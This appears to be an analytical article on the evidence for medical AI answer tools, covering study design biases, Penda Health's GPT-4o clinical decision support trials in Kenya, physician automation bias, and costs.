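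But the plan protects only the analysis. Feng and colleagues fixed it before analysing the data, when OpenEvidence may already have been collecting answers. They also write that only Feng, as an independent statistician, had access to the data. However, the company ran the survey, so readers have to trust that it passed on every response unchanged. There is no sign that it did otherwise, but using an outside survey firm would have removed the doubt.

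OpenEvidence also controlled the invitations, and its users responded almost twice as often as other doctors (2.4% against 1.3%). The researchers dealt with this fairly well by reporting the two groups separately, and OpenEvidence led in both.

The NYU team handled data collection better, because it didn't need any company's cooperation and no company could withhold a bad result. But the team retested only the general models on MedQA and HealthBench, which favoured its original conclusion, though this seems to have made little difference on MedQA.

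Both studies are weakest in their choice of questions. Palmer reports that OpenEvidence complained the NYU authors weren't transparent about how they selected the 100 queries. The complaint is fair, because a team that favoured chatbots could pick queries that suit them. Feng and colleagues describe their sampling rules in detail, but the questions came from a pool of more than seven million that OpenEvidence holds, so nobody outside the company can check that the sample was random.

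Blinding doesn't solve this problem, because doctors can rate answers honestly and still give higher ratings to the product that the questions suit. An outsider could avoid the problem by drawing equal numbers of questions from both sources and publishing the selection rules before any system answers.

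## Do better answers lead to better care?

Good AI answers can help clinicians make fewer mistakes, but a large trial that followed the patients found no clear benefit to their health. An answer helps a patient only if the clinician asks the right question, notices when the answer is wrong and acts on it when it is right. In the NYU and Real-POCQi studies, doctors rated answers to other people's questions rather than using them to treat patients, so neither study measured any of this. Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak there is "insufficient evidence" that any of these systems will improve patient outcomes.

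No published trial seems to have compared the patients of doctors who use a clinical tool with those of doctors who use a general model. The most detailed evidence from everyday care is about a general model used in Kenya.

### GPT-4o in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who can diagnose and prescribe after three years of study and a year's internship. In February 2024 Penda added a button called AI Consult to its electronic records. Clicking it sent the notes, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returned comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. The model had no extra medical training and no guidelines to consult.

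In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of these encounters from July to September 2024. They compared the clinician's notes before and after the advice.

| What the reviewers found | Encounters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Advice in line with local guidelines | 1,455 | 99% |
| Made-up or inaccurate content in the advice | 50 | 3.4% |
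| A potentially harmful recommendation | 115 | 7.8% |
| No change to the notes because of the advice | 917 | 62% |
| Advice removed or reduced a risk in the original notes | 118 | 8.0% |
| Harmful advice in the final notes, fully or partly | 67 | 4.6% |

Advice can follow the guidelines overall and still contain one bad recommendation, most often an unsuitable drug. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that the high average hid this harm. Follow-up reviews found no patient who had suffered from the advice.

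Kucharski, who brought this study into the argument over the NYU paper, wrote that clinicians ignored just over 60% of the suggestions. The exact figure, 62%, is a share of encounters, and in many of them the notes needed no correction. Better evidence of wasted advice comes from the 362 encounters, a quarter of the total, in which the notes contained a risk, the model gave helpful advice, and the clinician did not act on it.

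Kucharski also reported that clinicians were more likely to adopt harmful advice than helpful advice (58% versus 22%), although they adopted helpful advice in more encounters (118 versus 67). The two rates aren't quite comparable. A clinician had to change the notes to remove a risk, but could "adopt" some of the harmful advice by doing nothing, because it only endorsed a wrong test or treatment that was already there. The researchers audited the most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, including endorsements of this kind, and that many were judgment calls.

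### Fewer errors, but no clear gain for patients

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version that runs whenever the clinician moves on from an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis. It shows a green light if it finds no problem, a yellow one for optional advice, and a red one for a safety concern that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without this version. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14.

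Those figures imply that the reviewers found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool, and treatment errors in about 55%. Clinics that make fewer mistakes would have less to gain. Seven of the paper's 18 authors worked for OpenAI, which had an interest in the result. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

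A randomised trial of the same version then used patients' health as its main measure. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025, and analysed 9,347 of their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without the tool.

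After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The busiest clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the other. Given these results, a large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

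Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, called the findings "reassuring but also sobering". Expert reviewers rated the clinicians' diagnoses, notes and treatment plans more highly in the group that used the AI tool. But treatment seldom fails in primary care, partly because many patients recover anyway, so even a real improvement in decisions is hard to detect in patient outcomes. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, researchers might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

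Much of the benefit may have been lost because clinicians often did not fully follow the advice in the red alerts. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged 92% to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. A better model could have improved the other 8%, but clinicians followed the advice they already had fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered 72% of these decisions unjustified.

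### What doctors do with right and wrong answers

Fully trained physicians also get less from an LLM than its own scores suggest. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 US physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those with conventional resources only, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* reports that in a later trial of treatment decisions, doctors made better decisions with the LLM but still did no better than the LLM alone.

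In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered each question, then saw an answer with sources from CORA, a RAG system built for the study, and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

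By the study's counts, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so the doctors who used it did worse than it would have done alone. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they accepted its answer 64.3% of the time. Suppose CORA had been right every time, and the doctors had kept all 521 of their own correct answers and accepted corrections to the other 215 at the same rate. Their accuracy would have been:

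(521 + 0.643 × 215) ÷ 736 = 89.6%

Making the tool 12.5 points more accurate would therefore have made the doctors only 7 points more accurate. They might have trusted a perfect tool more, but only if they could tell it was perfect.

Doctors trusted CORA more when they thought a citation supported its answer, whether or not the answer was right. When CORA was right and the doctor was wrong, doctors accepted its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34.0% if they didn't. When CORA was wrong and the doctor was right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases without apparent support, but in only 8 of 23 cases with it. The numbers for CORA's wrong answers are small, and the researchers did not add or remove citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been more convincing in other ways. Still, the result suggests that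 relying on citations to catch errors is risky.

Training in AI doesn't fully protect doctors from bad AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, involved 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group received suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors, and its diagnostic scores were significantly lower.

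Supervision can work better when doctors know the field. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that the cardiologists in the AMIE trial usually spotted AMIE's hallucinations, and that it corrected itself when they asked about them. But those doctors had a patient's full records to check against, and a doctor looking up an unfamiliar drug has less.

### What else does a hospital have to weigh?

The NYU team did not measure speed, citation quality, privacy, or how well each product works with a hospital's records. Any of these could matter more to a hospital than a few tenths of a point in the doctors' ratings.

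A cited source needs to support the answer, not just exist. Doctors in the CORA experiment judged that 60.6% of the sources supported the answer they accompanied. A hospital could sample answers from each product and have specialists check whether the cited passages support the claims. Looking up sources also improves answers about recent medicine. With CORA's lookup, GPT-5 gained only 0.3 points on public dermatology questions, but 3.4 points on cases published after its training ended. Both figures exclude questions for which the search didn't find enough evidence.

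Penda chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models that could handle difficult questions better, because late advice is hard to use. It first considered checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. Slow, thorough answers suit cases that a doctor can think about overnight.

A doctor who pastes a patient's details into a personal chatbot account lacks the privacy protections of a hospital system like NYU Langone's internal GPT, even if the model is the same. Removing the details protects the patient but may also remove facts the answer depends on. The choice of tool therefore depends on the contract and the version of the product, which accuracy scores don't measure.

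**Integration with records.** Clinicians used Penda's original button in 47% of consultations. The later version checked every visit automatically, but clinicians begin to ignore alerts if there are too many. During testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another before the clinician had finished typing. Penda's engineers had to fix this problem, which a stronger model would not have solved.

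UpToDate Expert AI's high refusal rate matters less in a hospital that also offers a general model, because doctors can ask that model instead.

The NYU team's price list, in the *Peer Review File*, dates from February 2026. The last column gives the estimated yearly cost for a doctor who asks ten questions a day for 220 working days. The estimate assumes that each question uses 10,000 tokens of input, mostly documents found by a search, and 4,000 tokens of output, including the model's reasoning.

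| System | Price | Estimated cost per doctor per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 per million input tokens, $14 per million output tokens | $162 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 input, $12 output | $150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5 input, $25 output | $330 |
| OpenEvidence | Free for verified US clinicians, with advertising | $0 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | Individual subscription | About $699 |

The estimates for the general models leave out search fees and the cost of building and securing the software around them. A small practice might spend far more on that software than on tokens, while a large hospital can spread the expense over thousands of doctors. OpenEvidence is free but carries advertising, and neither study examined whether the ads influence what doctors prescribe.

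Model fees are small compared with the cost of care. In the Kenyan trial, they came to 4 cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group. This doesn't prove that the tool saved money overall, because the 4 cents covered only the model.

### How clinicians divide the work

Doctors can use more than one system. Adam Rodman, for example, uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups and a general model for tricky cases. He told Spichak that he regards OpenEvidence and UpToDate as reference materials, and that nobody expects a reference work by itself to affect patient outcomes. That is a fair description of a dose lookup, but it fits less well when a product recommends a whole treatment plan.

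Joel Selanikio prefers OpenEvidence, partly for its references, but said it would be "crazy" and a huge waste of resources to follow every recommendation it makes for every patient. Most of the evaluations overlook this problem. An answer that lists every possible medical test can earn points for completeness, but somebody has to pay for those tests and deal with the false alarms.

eMarketer's market analysis *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* predicts almost the reverse of Rodman's habit, with clinicians relying on specialised tools for high-stakes work and using general models for quick research, explanations and paperwork. The evidence doesn't settle which division of work is better. OpenEvidence's lead in the Real-POCQi study supports using it for lookups, as Rodman does. But the clinical tools did better in NOHARM, which used the kind of case that he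 would take to a general model.

### Was the study out of date when it appeared?

The physician Vinay Prasad thinks better answers lead to better care. In *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT* (2026), he points out that the newest answers were four months old when *Nature Medicine* published the study in June. He concludes that academic medicine is too slow to study these products. He also argues that accuracy will be the least important factor in which medical AI doctors use, behind speed and access to patient records.

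He is right about the scores. The order of the five products, the refusal rates, the prices and OpenEvidence's disorganised layout are all specific to particular versions, and a company can change any of them quickly. A hospital that chose Gemini in December 2026 because Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in February would be buying a different product. The NYU team told the reviewers that their results were "a snapshot of a rapidly evolving landscape".

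Other findings will last longer. The study gave buyers a good reason not to assume that a product is better because its maker built it for medicine. If a later version of one medical product proves better, that still won't justify assuming the same of others. One hundred questions will still be too few to compare rare harms, and the source of the questions can still favour one kind of product. How doctors respond to a persuasive citation depends on people as well as software, so it will probably change more slowly than the models do.

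Prasad's argument about what doctors will use is partly convincing, as Penda's choice of a faster model shows. But a fast tool with access to the records can spread bad advice as easily as good, so its accuracy needs testing even if it is popular with doctors.

The delay also came more from the journal than from the research. Vishwanath and colleagues posted their first results on 1 December 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro was weeks old. But RCQ, the best part of the study, exists only because of peer review. The team now has the private questions and the rating guide, so it could repeat that test on new versions and post the results within weeks. Selanikio told Spichak that medicine still lacks a framework for this kind of continued evaluation.
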